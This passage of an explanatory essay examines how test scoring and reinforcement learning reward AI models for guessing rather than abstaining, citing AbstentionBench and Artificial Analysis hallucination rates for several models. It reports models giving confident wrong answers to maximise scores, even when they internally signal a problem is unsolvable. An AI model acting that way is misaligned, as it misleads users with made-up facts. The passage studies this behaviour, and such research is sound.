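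| Points for a wrong answer | Expected score if it declines all 400 | Expected score if it guesses on all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 640 |
| −1/9 | 600 | 600 |
| −1 | 600 | 280 |

With no penalty, the model that makes 360 false statements gets the higher score. In general, if a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and declining earns nothing, then a guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p)k. Guessing pays when

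p > k/(1 + k)

This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1/(1 + k). At k = 0 the threshold is zero, so a model that maximises its score never abstains. At k = 1 it should abstain whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right.

Test scoring can change a model's weights only by influencing how the model is trained. Developers may choose between training methods by their test scores, or they may use the same grading as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, training will favour even a poor guess over "I don't know", which is never rewarded.

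Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report results consistent with this in *AbstentionBench*. They tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are explicitly trained. The reward for final answers is a plausible cause, but other effects of reasoning training, such as a habit of working on until some answer emerges, could also explain the average drop.

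*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable, but often do not abstain when it is unsolvable. Their difficulty is at least partly in using that information, which is closer to the gap between features and output in image networks.

In principle, reinforcement learning should also respond differently from ordinary training to a wrong answer key. If the key gives 7143 for 3012 + 2473, ordinary training pushes the model towards 7143. In reinforcement learning, a model that can add may produce the true answer, 5485, in all 16 of its attempts. None is rewarded, so a method that compares attempts gives no signal to change the weights. By this reasoning, random errors in the key mostly waste training examples. A common slip in the key, such as 5385, is more dangerous, because the model may sometimes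 produce that answer, get a reward for it and learn something false.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, says that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software features. A single penalty for wrong answers would therefore not suit every task.

### How often current models guess

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis designed the AA-Omniscience benchmark to reward abstention. Its questions are hard, have short factual answers and cover 42 topics, from law to software. Models get no search tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining scores zero.

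The firm also reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. In the original results, this rate had little to do with accuracy. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%.

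The current version of the test, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and excludes any that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the two lowest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and the older GPT-6 Astra both had rates of 50%.

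A model can easily get a low hallucination rate by declining too often. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and in the original results its overall score of zero would have put it fourth out of 36 models. Coverage and selective risk show more clearly what a model loses by declining. The values in the table are calculated from the published scores, ignoring partly right answers. For Claude Opus 5.5, the accuracy is also derived from the overall score of 48 and the hallucination rate.

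| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 83% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives more right answers than either Gemini model, but about one in five of its answers is wrong. Argon answers only half of the questions and is rarely wrong on those. These figures don't show which model is better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 might match Argon's error rate if it withheld its least certain answers, but checking this would require its accuracy at 50% coverage. Carbon's results are more informative. It answered ten percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon did, and only about two and a half points more of them wrongly.

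The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model a rate of 15% on the earlier version of the test, compared with 4% on the new one. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. With a penalty of one point, the two models still had almost the same overall score on the earlier version, 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra, because GPT-6 Astra's extra right answers made up for its extra wrong ones.

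Strong models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Grading alone can't explain the differences, since all the leading developers face much the same public tests. The figures also don't show that label noise is responsible, because Artificial Analysis tests finished models and doesn't measure how many false answers were in their training data. Many of the missed questions probably also ask for facts that the model never learned, so no layer holds a right answer for a probe to recover. Du and colleagues' addition model, by contrast, could compute the true sum but output the memorised one. To measure the effect of label noise on abstention, researchers could train copies of one model on the same questions with different shares of wrong answers, then compare how often each copy declines new questions at the same level of accuracy.
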